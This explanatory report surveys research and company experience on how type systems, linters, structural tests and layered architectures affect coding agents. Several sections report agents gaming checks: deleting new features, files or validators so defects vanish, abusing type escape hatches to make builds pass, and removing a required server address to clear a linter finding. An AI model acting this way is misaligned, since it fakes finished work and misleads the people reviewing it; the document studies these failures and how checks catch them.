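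Detecting the errors also did little to produce correct programs. When another model, o3-mini, tried to repair the faulty answers, the share of GPT-4's DS-1000 answers that ran without crashing rose from 76.8% to 85.3%, but the share that were correct rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%. The results were slightly worse when the repair prompt included Pyright's findings, at 82.1% and 48.7%.

### Typed and untyped languages

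Python got type declarations long after it came into wide use, and programmers can leave them out. Languages such as OCaml check types everywhere. Jane Street wrote in 2026 that agents working in its own version of OCaml "benefit a ton from universal guarantees", because a type can rule out an error for all inputs while a test covers only some. The firm also values types because they give the agent feedback and leave reviewers less to verify.

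Jane Street's experience persuaded it to invest in full formal verification, which for 25 years it had considered too expensive for most purposes. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 25 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. Jane Street now expects agents to make such proofs much cheaper, though it finds they still need human guidance with complex ones.

This is the judgment of one firm with unusual expertise in types, and it includes no measurements. Miranda-Pena and colleagues took many measurements, but only in Python. Neither source compares agents doing the same work with and without types. Even a direct comparison of OCaml and Python would be hard to interpret, because models have seen far more Python in training. A fairer experiment would give the same agent the same project twice, once with the type checker and once without.

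### Ways around the types

Most languages have escape hatches, which are permitted ways to switch off a rule locally. A common one is the cast, which tells the type checker to treat a value as a different type. How much protection a type gives therefore depends on the language. Kern notes that TypeScript's type system has gaps by design, and that Java programs can use reflection to change another module's private data. In Python, privacy is mostly a naming convention. Go doesn't let reflection change private fields, and Rust requires programmers to mark code that does so as "unsafe".

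Escape hatches are usually easy to find because they have distinctive names. Jane Street tracks OCaml's escape hatches, such as the function `Obj.magic`, and says a team can ban them from most of its code. A linter can enforce the ban.

Code that follows the type rules but defeats their purpose is harder to stop. Kern describes a function that takes a visitor's text and rebuilds it one character at a time from a table of approved one-character strings. The result counts as trusted, although the visitor chose every character. Kern says this hasn't been a significant problem at Google, because the trick is so obviously inappropriate that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it. He designed the method to prevent accidental errors by well-intentioned developers, not to stop malicious ones. Agents sometimes abuse escape hatches to get a build to pass, and an agent that can edit `safedb`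 can also remove the restriction. A person should therefore approve any change to that package or to the list of exceptions.

### Old code and rules that change

Google's experience suggests that the effort of retrofitting an existing codebase can be manageable. Slides from an earlier talk by Kern, *Preventing Security Bugs through Software Design*, give the effort of converting all of the company's existing database calls as a "few person-quarters". Between 1% and 2% of the calls needed an exception, for example in a tool that lets staff type queries by hand. A smaller company doesn't have hundreds of applications to benefit from the work, but it also has fewer calls to convert. Once the team has changed the function's type, the compiler lists every call that still needs work, which makes the conversion a convenient task for an agent.

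A team can also leave old code as it is. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities declined because the team concentrated on new code, even though most of the existing code remained in C and C++. King also warns that it probably isn't worth restructuring a whole application to remove a single "impossible" error.

Sean Goedecke objects to the approach itself. He argues, in passages that Mill (2025) quotes in *'Make invalid states unrepresentable' considered harmful*, that code should be more flexible than the model of the business behind it, because somebody will eventually have to do something the constraints forbid. A manager at the refund company might want to give an angry customer more than the purchase price, and if a type rules this out, granting that small favour would require a programming project. This is a good reason not to build business policy too deeply into types, but it has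 little force against the query rule, which doesn't depend on business policy.

### Interfaces the model has not seen

A model has seen Go's standard database package many times in training but has never seen `safedb`, so it may guess at functions that `safedb` doesn't have. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, studied a similar problem with Python frameworks that change so fast that a model's knowledge of them is out of date. Of 100 files that models including Mistral and DeepSeek had written, 84 contained at least one faulty import statement. The most common error, 93 of 228, was importing something that exists from the wrong place. Newer models make this mistake too. In one program of about 60 lines, GPT-5.2 wrote three imports that didn't work with the current version of the library.

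Majdoub and colleagues chose these frameworks because they change quickly, so the error rate would probably be lower for a stable in-house package. They also tested a system that looks up the current documentation, writes the code and then checks it. On 300 tasks, it reduced library errors by 38% to 55% compared with ordinary prompting across five models, including GPT-5, and improved correctness by up to 16%.

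A few lines of documentation for `safedb` can go in the repository, where the agent can read them before it writes a query. If it still guesses wrong, the compiler rejects the call and the agent has to try again. The agent is more likely to remember the function's name in the standard package, but with that package, a query with a customer's name pasted into it compiles and runs.

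## What does an agent do when a checker reports a broken rule?

A type such as `queryText` keeps a badly built query from compiling. Most linters and structural tests instead report a broken rule after the agent has written the code, so the result depends on how the agent responds.

### From the finding to the repair

The refund service's second rule forbids service code to print to the console. Suppose an agent adds a line to `service/refund.go` that prints "refund failed" and the order number. If the team has set up a hook, the following happens:

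1. The hook runs the linter on the edited file. The linter converts the text into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the program, and searches it for forbidden patterns. In this case the pattern is a call to one of Go's print functions from a file in the `service` folder.
2. The linter outputs a finding with the file, the line and a message, and the program around the model appends this text to the prompt.
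3. The model proposes another edit.
4. The hook runs the linter again. If the finding is still there, or the edit has caused a new one, the cycle repeats until the linter reports nothing or the agent reaches a limit on attempts.

The model may know nothing about the rule except what the message contains. A bare message might look like this:

```
service/refund.go:48:2: use of fmt.Println is forbidden
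```

The agent can clear this finding in several ways. It can delete the line, in which case staff never learn that the refund failed. It can switch to Go's standard `log` package, which also writes to the console unless somebody configures it otherwise. Or it can use the company's logging system, which is what the team wanted. A better message names that repair:

```
service/refund.go:48:2: service code must not print to the console, because
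staff search for messages in the logging system. Replace fmt.Println with
applog.Error and keep the text and the order number.
See service/payout.go, line 31, for an example.
```

In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler recommends putting repair instructions in linter messages, and Lopopolo's team at OpenAI wrote its messages this way. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) supports the idea with research on compiler errors. Agents with access to a compiler made 75% fewer syntax errors and 87% fewer references to functions that don't exist. The compiler's messages for both kinds of error stated clearly what was wrong. The agents had more trouble with errors whose messages were ambiguous, such as code in the wrong programming language.

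A longer message isn't always better, though. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) compares repair hints at five levels of detail for code that doesn't compile. The least detailed hints improved results by only 2.5 percentage points, but the two most detailed levels also helped less than the middle one. These hints described a general strategy without file names or line numbers, so the result is weak evidence about how detailed a message should be when it gives the location of a problem.

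### Wynter's experiment with planted defects

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested whether coding agents fix violations of project rules better when a checker reports them. The study used ten open-source projects in five programming languages and 30 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project), each adding a small feature. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of them and left the other five correct. Some defects, such as console output in service code or a data-layer module that imports a web route, would also break the refund service's rules. Others included a new command without the test that the project requires, and a renamed function whose callers still used the old name.

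Claude Code worked on the pull requests with three Anthropic models: the small Haiku 4.5, the medium-sized Sonnet 5.5 and the large Fable 5.1. In one arrangement, the agent worked alone and was told to review the change against the project's conventions and structure and fix any problems. In the other, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no finished patch. If findings remained after the first attempt, the agent got a second session. Every model worked on every pull request five times in each arrangement, giving 125 runs per model and arrangement on the defective pull requests.

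Wynter counted a run as a repair only if all the planted defects were gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there. By this measure, Haiku repaired 26% of runs when working alone and 69% when given the checker's findings. Sonnet's rate rose from 46% to 90%, and Fable's from 45% to 93%. Sonnet with findings repaired twice as many runs as Fable alone, and cost an average of $0.17 per change compared with Fable's $0.91.

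The gains came from rules that an agent can't infer from the code. The table shows the number of repaired runs for each kind of defect, first for agents working alone and then for agents given the checker's findings. These counts still include repairs that failed to compile.

| Kind of defect | Runs per model | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code, such as a broken call | 15 | 15 → 11 | 15 → 15 | 14 → 15 |
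| Project convention, such as no console output | 40 | 11 → 38 | 20 → 40 | 21 → 40 |
| Architecture rule, such as a forbidden import or a missing test | 45 | 5 → 35 | 19 → 41 | 13 → 45 |
| Two or three defects at once | 25 | 4 → 23 | 5 → 22 | 8 → 25 |

Without a checker, an agent has to discover that a rule exists and decide whether its change breaks that rule before it can repair anything. The checker's findings make both steps unnecessary. Since all three models could usually make the repair, Wynter suggests that much of the difference between models on such tasks comes from how well they discover the rules.

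On defects that were visible in the code, Haiku did worse with findings than without them because of a single pull request. The pull request added a required argument to a function but left four existing calls without it, and CodeAssure reported only one of those calls. In four of five runs, Haiku corrected the reported call and stopped, although it had repaired the defect every time without findings. The larger models gave the argument a default value, which fixed all four calls. A weaker model may treat the findings as a complete list, so a checker should report every affected line. CodeAssure now does this for this pull request.

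Agents working without the checker also changed correct code. On the five correct pull requests, Haiku edited the code in 64% of runs, while Sonnet and Fable edited it in every run. Fable deleted the whole feature in 5 of its 25 runs. With the checker, which reported nothing, the agents left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. Much of this difference may come from the instructions, because an agent told to fix the reported findings has nothing to do when there are none.

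### How far to trust the result

Wynter's company, CodeAssure Labs, sells the checker. To reduce the risk of bias, Wynter wrote the defects and the scoring rules before running any agent, and published the outcome of every run. Outsiders can therefore recompute the statistics, but must sign a confidentiality agreement to see the agents' changes or exact instructions.

The design also favoured the checker. CodeAssure had each project's rules, including rules covering the types of defect that Wynter planted, and it detected all 31 defects. A real team's rules would have gaps. The agents that received findings also had a narrower task and could use a second session, so the findings may not explain the whole gain.

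None of the agents could compile code or run tests. This hurt the agents with findings, because some of their repairs in Rust and C++ called functions that don't exist or otherwise failed to compile. Fable with findings had a perfect score before the compile check. The lack of a compiler also hurt the agents working alone, since building the Rust projects would have exposed six of the 31 defects. An experiment in which every agent has a compiler might find a smaller gap between the two groups.

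Wynter also ran nine free tools on the pull requests with their standard settings, including the linters Semgrep and Pylint and the Rust compiler. Together they detected 8 of the 31 defects. The Rust build found six of these, three of them because a forbidden dependency between packages created a cycle. None of the tools comes with a rule such as "the data layer must not import the web layer", because such a rule is specific to one project. Several accept custom rules, but somebody has to write them first. Wynter therefore takes the comparison as evidence that knowing a project's rules is valuable, and not as proof that CodeAssure is the better analyser. In one Python pull request, Pylint found all four broken calls, while CodeAssure reported one.

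General advice from another model didn't significantly change repair rates either. Wynter had GitHub Copilot review the pull requests in its default configuration, passed its comments to Haiku and Sonnet, and compared their repair rates with those of the same models working alone. Copilot reviewed the code against general good practice, and Wynter didn't test whether it would do better with the project's rules in its instructions.

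### Repairs that delete the feature

Many of the planted defects were in files that the pull request had just added. An agent can remove such a defect by deleting the file, which literally satisfies an instruction to fix the problems that the pull request introduced. This is specification gaming, and the largest model, Fable, did it most often. Working alone, it removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs.

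CodeAssure includes a check that reports when an agent removes a file that the pull request added. Wynter repeated all the runs with this check turned off to measure its effect. The table gives the number of runs, out of 125, in which the agent removed the feature, followed by the share of runs in which the repair compiled and kept the feature.

| Arrangement | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
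|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 13 removed, 26% repaired | 31 removed, 46% repaired | 44 removed, 45% repaired |
| Findings, deletion check off | 19 removed, 54% repaired | 29 removed, 70% repaired | 17 removed, 85% repaired |
| Findings, deletion check on | 7 removed, 69% repaired | 2 removed, 90% repaired | 0 removed, 93% repaired |

Without the deletion check, the findings barely reduced removals for Sonnet and increased them for Haiku. With it, agents rewrote the code instead of deleting it. The improvement in the repair rate was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Fable, partly because nine of Fable's rewrites in one project didn't compile. The check also made each change 13% to 42% more expensive because more runs needed a second session.

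These deletions are easy to miss. With the deletion check off, a team that looked only at whether the defect was gone would have recorded a success rate of 86% to 100%.

The check looks for files that an agent has removed or emptied, so it can miss smaller deletions. In two Python pull requests, the planted defect was a forbidden import between the service layer and the schema layer, which describes the form of the data. In 21 runs, the agent kept the file but deleted a validator, the code that checked incoming data. This removed the forbidden import, but also the behaviour that the pull request was supposed to add. Reporting deleted functions too would catch some of these cases.

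### When obeying a finding breaks the program

CodeAssure raised no false alarms on Wynter's five correct pull requests. General security linters raise them much more often. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) examines how models respond to these linters.

Lunghi and colleagues wrote a program that runs Semgrep each time a model completes a line of Python. If Semgrep reports a broken rule, the program stops the model, removes the flagged code and passes on Semgrep's message in one of two ways. The Comment method inserts the message into the code as a comment. The Steering method adds the message and a recommended fix to the prompt, with an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. The model then continues from the point before the flagged code. The researchers compared these methods with older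 ones in which the model completes the whole program and then revises it over several rounds.

The experiment covered three open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the more capable DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and three sets of tasks. The researchers measured security independently of the linters that guided the models. They used security tests for one set, attacked the running program for another, and used a language model as a judge for the third, RiskyPy. The judge's verdicts are only a rough guide to security, since the two human experts who checked them agreed with each other on 33 of 50 programs.

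Linter findings significantly improved security for only one combination of model and task set, DeepSeek on RiskyPy. RiskyPy's tasks were chosen because linters flag typical solutions, so this was the most favourable setting. Steering raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. An older method called FDSP, which revises the program until the linter reports nothing, reached 66.2%. However, having the model criticise its own code without a linter reached 63.5%, so most of the gain may not have required findings.

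Steering used far fewer output tokens (the units of text a model produces and its provider charges for) than the other two methods. It used 1.7 times as many as writing the program once, compared with 9.8 times for FDSP and 18.3 times for self-criticism. Across all models and tasks, the two new methods used 0.9 to 1.9 times the tokens of an unguided attempt, while the older ones used up to 24.1 times. The new methods saved less time than tokens, because running the linter after every line is slow. With DeepSeek, Steering took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long as an unguided attempt.

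With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs that the judge considered secure rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%.

Whether a finding helped depended on the model and the repair the rule required. For the main rules, the table shows the number of programs Steering made secure minus the number it broke, per 100 cases. Each figure is based on 18 to 99 cases.

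| What the rule flags | Usual repair | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | Replace it with a safer parser | +28 | +3 | −6 |
| `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code | Restructure the program | +64 | −33 | −32 |
| A command that runs through the system shell | Rebuild the command as a list of arguments | −2 | −4 | −28 |
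| A server that accepts connections from any address | None, because the task requires it | −23 | −16 | −26 |

Fixing a violation of the XML rule takes only a local substitution, and this was the only rule that helped more than one model. Removing `eval` usually means rebuilding the code around it. DeepSeek could do this, but the Qwen models often removed the call and failed to produce a working replacement. The larger Qwen model, with five times as many parameters, did about as badly as the smaller one.

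The last row of the table comes from the BaxBench tasks, whose specification requires the server to listen on 0.0.0.0 so that programs outside its container can reach it. A Semgrep rule flags this setting. The prompt told the models to put the task first, but they removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance, and it can look like a security gain. With DeepSeek, the share of applications that the researchers could attack successfully fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, because nobody could connect to many of them.

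Models don't obey every finding. Another rule flags requests to web addresses that the program computes while running. Many RiskyPy tasks call for such requests, and DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of cases. This result and Richardson's experience show that a team can't count on an agent to obey a correct finding or to reject a wrong one.

These models wrote single files and couldn't run them, so they couldn't detect that the server was unreachable. A coding agent that runs the tests might detect this and restore the address. Keeping such a finding from reaching the agent would still be better, as Lunghi and colleagues recommend. For example, the refund service's start-up code prints to the console for a good reason, so the team should exclude that file in the linter's settings instead of telling the agent to ignore the finding.

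### Why fewer findings can be misleading

Lunghi and colleagues also scored the RiskyPy programs with the linters themselves. On three models, they compared unguided attempts with each of four methods that use linter findings. The share of programs that worked and had no findings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and were secure, according to the independent judge, rose significantly in only two.

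One reason for the gap is false alarms. Between 39% and 52% of the working programs that the linters flagged were already secure, so clearing those findings couldn't make them safer. In other cases, the model changed the code enough that the rule no longer matched, but the program remained insecure. The linters also missed many weaknesses. On SecEvalPlus, the third set of tasks, they flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. A team that judges its agent by the number of remaining findings would see a large improvement in all these cases.

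Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, found a similar gap for maintainability, which is how easily people can read and change the code. Kadam gave four models up to three maintainability findings per round, and kept a revision only if it passed the example tests and had fewer findings. This left 61% to 64% fewer findings than a single attempt did on every model, from the fairly weak gpt-oss-120b to Claude Opus 5.5. Kadam also used the same number of model calls to make four independent attempts, and kept the one that ranked best on the example tests and the linters. This left more findings than revising did, but a language-model judge rated the code more maintainable on all four models.

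### What repeated feedback does to working code

A repair can introduce a new bug, which linters mostly can't detect. In *LintEval*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models to clear 171,662 linter findings from 13,061 working solutions to programming-contest problems without changing what the programs do. Only 68.3% of the programs that GPT-5.4-mini revised still passed their tests, and in those the number of findings fell by 90.4%. When the researchers asked for the same clean-up without listing the findings, 95.4% of the programs still passed, but the number of findings fell by only 45.4%. The list showed the model where to edit, but it also seems to have led to riskier changes.

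Repeating the feedback did not fix the damage. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds with mini-SWE-agent on three models. From the first round to the third, the reduction in findings grew by 9.0 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, 10.0 for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 1.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The share of programs that passed their tests fell slightly for all three, by 1.6, 3.8 and 1.2 points respectively.

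Compiling the code isn't enough to catch such errors. Of GPT-5.4-mini's failed revisions, 82.5% compiled and ran but produced a wrong answer. The agent therefore has to rerun the tests after it clears a finding.

The failure rates are probably higher than a team would see in daily use. The average program in LintEval had 13 findings, about two-thirds of them stylistic, in 61 lines, whereas an agent that works with a linter from the start would usually face one or two at a time. GPT-5.4-mini's revisions passed 82.1% of the time on programs with a single finding and 63.9% of the time on programs with more than ten.

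Results for newer models are mixed. On programming contests held after the models were trained, Kadam's rounds of linter feedback had no measurable effect on correctness. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks in which an agent changes a whole repository, the success rate of Opus 5.5 fell from 75% to 66%, while the other three models showed no clear change. The success rate of Opus 5.5 fell almost as much when it planned its work first or criticised its own code, so the linter's findings may not have been the specific cause.

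### Which rules suit this treatment

Feedback works best when the checker can locate the violation, the agent can repair it in place, and the task doesn't require the code that the rule forbids. The console rule meets all three conditions. The linter reports the exact line, replacing one call repairs it, and the start-up code is the only place where the service needs to print. The query rule is similar, since the agent only has to move the customer's name out of the query text.

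Local repairs like these are common, at least for compiler errors. *Trellis* (2026) reports that coding agents introduced at least one compiler error along the way in 24% to 37% of the attempts that produced a final patch. In 40% to 60% of the successful repairs, changing the lines of the original edit would have been enough.

A forbidden import is harder to fix. A structural test can locate it, but the proper repair may involve several files. For example, if the data layer needs the web layer's date-formatting function, the agent should move that function to a package both layers are allowed to use. But the agent could also pass the test by deleting the formatted dates, as Wynter's agents deleted the validators. The test's error message should name the package where shared code belongs, and the service needs another test that fails if the dates disappear.

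Rules about missing code are awkward because the checker has no faulty line to report. In Wynter's study, a defect remained in 16 of the runs with findings and the deletion check. In ten of these, the agent had failed to add a test that the project requires. For such a rule, the message can at least name the file the agent should create and an existing test to use as a model.

The refund policy is a poor candidate for a linter rule. If a linter flags any code that allows refunds after 30 days, and the company then runs a promotion that allows them for up to 60, the finding would contradict the agent's task of adding the promotion. The agent might remove the promotion to clear the finding.

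## Do strict architectures help agents or hinder them?

The rule against importing the web layer into the data layer is part of an architecture, a plan that divides a program into parts and sets which parts may depend on which others. Two companies that build software with agents say strict architectures let them work faster. But in the main experiment on the question, agents that had to follow architectural requirements wrote programs that failed more tests.

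### Layers and the test that guards them

A layered architecture orders the parts of a program and allows dependencies in only one direction. In the refund service, the web layer may import the service layer, and the service layer may import the data layer, but not the reverse. The team can then test the code that handles records without starting a web server.

Go enforces part of this by itself, because its compiler rejects imports that form a circle. If `web` imports `service`, `service` imports `data` and `data` imports `web`, the build fails. But suppose the function that formats dates is in a small package of its own, `web/format`, which imports none of the others. The data layer can import that package without creating a circle, so the program compiles although it breaks the rule. A structural test can catch this:

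```go
func TestDataDoesNotImportWeb(t *testing.T) {
	out, err := exec.Command("go", "list", "-deps", "refunds/data/...").Output()
	if err != nil {
		t.Fatal(err)
	}
	for _, pkg := range strings.Fields(string(out)) {
		if strings.HasPrefix(pkg, "refunds/web") {
			t.Errorf("the data layer must not import %s; "+
				"move code that both layers need to refunds/shared", pkg)
		}
	}
}
```

The `go list` command prints every package that the data layer uses, directly or through another package. The test fails if any of them is in the web folder.

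This test only protects the folder it names. If an agent puts new code for payment records in a folder called `records`, that code can import anything. *ArchGuard-APR* (2026) describes a stricter system, which repairs programs under similar rules and in which a file that belongs to no known component can invalidate the whole report. According to the paper, such a system can check code against a design that people have reviewed, but can't establish that the design is right.

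Import statements don't reveal every dependency either. For example, the web layer can pass one of its functions to the data layer, which then calls it without importing anything. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ten checkers found an average of 77% of the dependencies.

Writing the test also requires a precise rule. Ghimire and Damian searched the rules files of open-source projects and found 357 sentences that restricted dependencies, but they could turn only 176 of them into checks, which a language model drafted. Their program then reported that 51 rules had been broken since they were written. On review, 18 of these reports were wrong or unconfirmed, mostly because the check didn't match what the rule's author meant. A person should therefore read any structural test that an agent derives from a written rule.

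### OpenAI's million lines

The best-known case for strict layers is the OpenAI project that Lopopolo described in February 2026. His team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken ten times as long. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product.

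The team divided the program into business domains, such as app settings, and gave each domain the same layers in a fixed order: Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI. Dependencies may run in only one direction along this order. Functions that concern every domain, such as login and usage measurement, could easily lead to imports in all directions, so they enter each domain through a single interface called Providers. Codex wrote custom linters and structural tests that reject every other dependency.

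Linters also enforce a log format, naming conventions and a maximum file size. Within these limits, agents have a lot of freedom. They must parse incoming data at the boundary, as King recommends, but they can choose which library to use. Lopopolo writes that companies usually postpone an architecture like this until they have hundreds of engineers, but that with coding agents it is "an early prerequisite".

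The project still needed regular cleaning. Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including bad ones, and the team used to spend every Friday removing what it called "AI slop". When people could no longer keep up, the team wrote "golden principles", such as using shared utility packages instead of writing new helper functions. Agents now regularly scan the code for deviations and open small pull requests to fix them, most of which take a person less than a minute to review.

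Few checks block a merge in this repository. Human review is optional, and if a test fails only intermittently, the team often reruns it instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce so much code, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting delays too much work, though he says the same policy would be irresponsible in a project with less output. The policy would also be a poor fit for the refund service, because correcting the code doesn't recover money already paid out.

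OpenAI makes the agent it praises, and the project had no comparison group. The team also gave Codex access to a browser, logs and performance measurements, and organised the documentation for it, so no one can tell how much the layers contributed. Lopopolo doesn't report how often agents broke the layer rules or how many bugs reached users. He adds that the team doesn't know how well the architecture will hold up over several years.

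### Red Hat's migration

A second account comes from an older codebase. In *Engineering an AI-ready code base* (2026), Riccardo Forina of Red Hat describes the rewrite of a web interface that administrators use to manage access to the company's cloud services. The old and new versions share a repository, and the rules for keeping them separate are complicated. For example, some parts of the new version must use the new permission system, while others may still use the old one. Only the data layer may import the packages that call the company's servers.

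These rules had existed only in chat messages, review comments and people's heads. The team spent a day writing them down in an AGENTS.md file of about 200 lines, and turned the most important ones into four custom lint rules. The lint rules include the exceptions, so nobody has to remember them.

Forina says that before this, the coding tool Cursor imported code across the boundary between the versions, and every change needed correction. Afterwards, its first attempt was usually right. Commits rose from about 12 a month to 53 in January 2026. Forina reviewed all the code, some more lightly than the rest.

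Commits are a poor measure of progress, though, and the migration may have reached a stage with many mechanical changes. Forina gives no count of rule violations before and after. He also attributes most of the improvement to the rules file and describes the linter as a safety net, so the case supports stating an architecture clearly at least as much as enforcing it.

### The Constraint Decay experiment

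Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, had agents build the same program under increasingly strict requirements. The program was the server side of a blogging service, with articles, comments and user profiles. Each task named one of eight web frameworks, which are libraries that receive requests and pass them to the program's own code. The prompt could add three kinds of requirement:

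- **Architecture:** four layers in separate folders, each depending only on the layer below
- **Database:** either SQLite or PostgreSQL
- **ORM:** an object-relational mapper, a library that lets the program handle database records as objects instead of writing SQL

These requirements can be combined in ten valid ways, including none at all, which gives 80 tasks across the eight frameworks. The researchers grouped the tasks into four levels, from no added requirements to all three. They tested each finished program with 32 requests and 291 assertions, or individual checks on the responses. Other programs then checked whether the code followed the requirements, and a run that broke one scored zero.

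Among the combinations of model and agent program that did well without added requirements, the share of assertions passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels. For some weaker combinations, it fell almost to zero. The best combination passed all 291 assertions in only 8.3% of its runs at the highest level. The agents also processed an average of 3.1 million input tokens per run at that level, compared with 1.0 million at the lowest.

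The researchers ran every model they report on, except a very weak one, on a subset of 16 tasks in which they added the requirements in the same order. The table shows the share of assertions that the stronger combinations passed.

| Model and agent program | No added requirements | Layers | Layers and PostgreSQL | Layers, PostgreSQL and ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
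| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, mini-SWE-agent | 87.7% | 66.4% | 54.2% | 52.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 81.6% | 60.6% | 53.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2, mini-SWE-agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 76.7% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 16.6% |

Layers alone lowered the scores of most of these combinations by 14 to 29 points, but MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly better with them. Each figure covers only four tasks, so small differences mean little.

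Across all the tasks, requiring a database lowered scores more than requiring layers. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single requirement. PostgreSQL lowered the score by an average of 19.3 points, SQLite by 14.3 and layers by 9.1, while either ORM changed it by less than two points. A database requirement makes the program itself harder to write, in addition to constraining how the code is arranged. Without that requirement, an agent can keep the articles in memory, which is much easier, so part of the "decay" comes from asking for a harder program.

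### Why the programs failed

The agents rarely failed by breaking the stated rules. Ignoring violations and counting only the assertions reduced the average loss from 30 points to 28. Most of the programs that failed had a suitable structure but behaved incorrectly.

Dente and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the failed runs of two models. About 71% of each model's failures were logic errors, in which the server started but gave wrong responses. In nearly half of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors, a query returned the wrong records or the program misused the database library and crashed. Half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors came from one default setting in the Fastify framework that rejects certain requests with no content.

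The framework also made a large difference. With three of the models, agents passed about half of the assertions in Express, Koa and Flask, but only about a quarter in Django and FastAPI. Programs in the first three frameworks define most of their behaviour explicitly. Django relies more on conventions, such as finding code by its name and location, and FastAPI derives checks on incoming data from type declarations, so an agent can break a program in either framework without writing anything that looks wrong.

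Familiarity may matter as well. Hono is about as simple as Express, but agents using it passed only 18.5% of assertions. It needed an adapter to run in the experiment, and the researchers suspect models have seen few examples of that setup. Lopopolo's team preferred "boring" technologies, partly because they are stable and appear often in training data.

### Five descriptions of the same architecture

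A team also has to decide how to describe an architecture to an agent. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, tested five descriptions of a task-management program with seven components. Its services had to communicate by publishing events and could not call each other directly. The descriptions contained the same information in different forms:

- ordinary prose
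- diagrams in a text format called Mermaid, with a numbered list of rules
- OpenAPI, a standard format for describing the requests that a server accepts
- C4, a notation that describes a system as a hierarchy of parts
- TypeScript interfaces, which declare each service's functions and data types in code, with a list of import rules

Six models each built the program three times from each description, for 90 trials in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the results from 1 to 10 for completeness, code quality and adherence to the architecture and its rules.

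The format hardly mattered for Sonnet 4.6, whose average scores ranged from 8.33 to 8.50. It mattered more for weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 5.58 with prose and 7.25 with OpenAPI. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented a third of the required web addresses when working from prose, but all of them from TypeScript interfaces. Canedo suggests that interfaces help because they are already code, so the model doesn't have to translate a description into a structure.

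Stronger models weren't always less sensitive to format. The gap between the best and worst formats was 0.92 points for GPT-5 and 0.83 for the weaker GPT-5-mini. The largest gap, 2.42 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, came mostly from an unusually low score with TypeScript interfaces, the format that helped Gemini Flash so much. The results are a reason to try several formats with a weaker model, but they don't identify a best format, because each combination had only three trials and there were no significance tests.

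Canedo also gave Sonnet the required features without describing an architecture. It averaged 5.08, compared with 8.42 when it had the prose description. This difference is weaker evidence for architecture than it seems, because two of the four scores measured adherence to a design the agent had never seen. All three programs ran and handled every required web address, so an agent can write a working program without being given an architecture, though it won't invent the one a team has in mind.

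The scores also showed a weakness of import checks. In 11 of the 90 trials, the automated checker found no violation, but the judge gave a score of 5 or less for following the rules. Some of these programs passed one service to another at startup, which let the services call each other directly without an import.

### Does enforcement explain the difference?

Dente and colleagues, like Canedo, put the rules in the prompt and checked compliance after the agent had finished. OpenAI's agents received linter messages while they worked. If agents forget or misread written rules, this difference could explain why strict architectures seem to help in one setting and hurt in the other.

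Long lists of rules are harder to follow. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), the average compliance rate per rule across 15 models fits 72% × 0.922^(k−1), where k is the number of rules. That is 72% for a single rule and about 30% for each of twelve. The rules tested were general instructions, not architectural ones.

In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) compared stated rules with enforced ones. GPT-5.2 worked on 300 bug reports from 12 Python projects, each with an AGENTS.md file that a model had compiled from the project's documentation and settings. In one setup, the agent had only this file. In another, a program had turned the file into checks, and the agent had up to five rounds to correct violations.

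Enforcement raised the share of patches without violations from 67.0% to 88.3%. The share of bugs that the agent fixed also rose, from 53.0% to 57.3%, a statistically significant increase. The first result favours enforcement because the same checks were used to measure compliance. People who reviewed a sample of the checks' findings on existing code judged 83% to be correct. The agent that had only the file got no extra attempts, but these alone probably don't explain the gain, because another agent had up to five rounds of comments from an AI reviewer and did no better than the one with only the file. About a third of the checks concerned architecture, and the rest covered commands and coding style.

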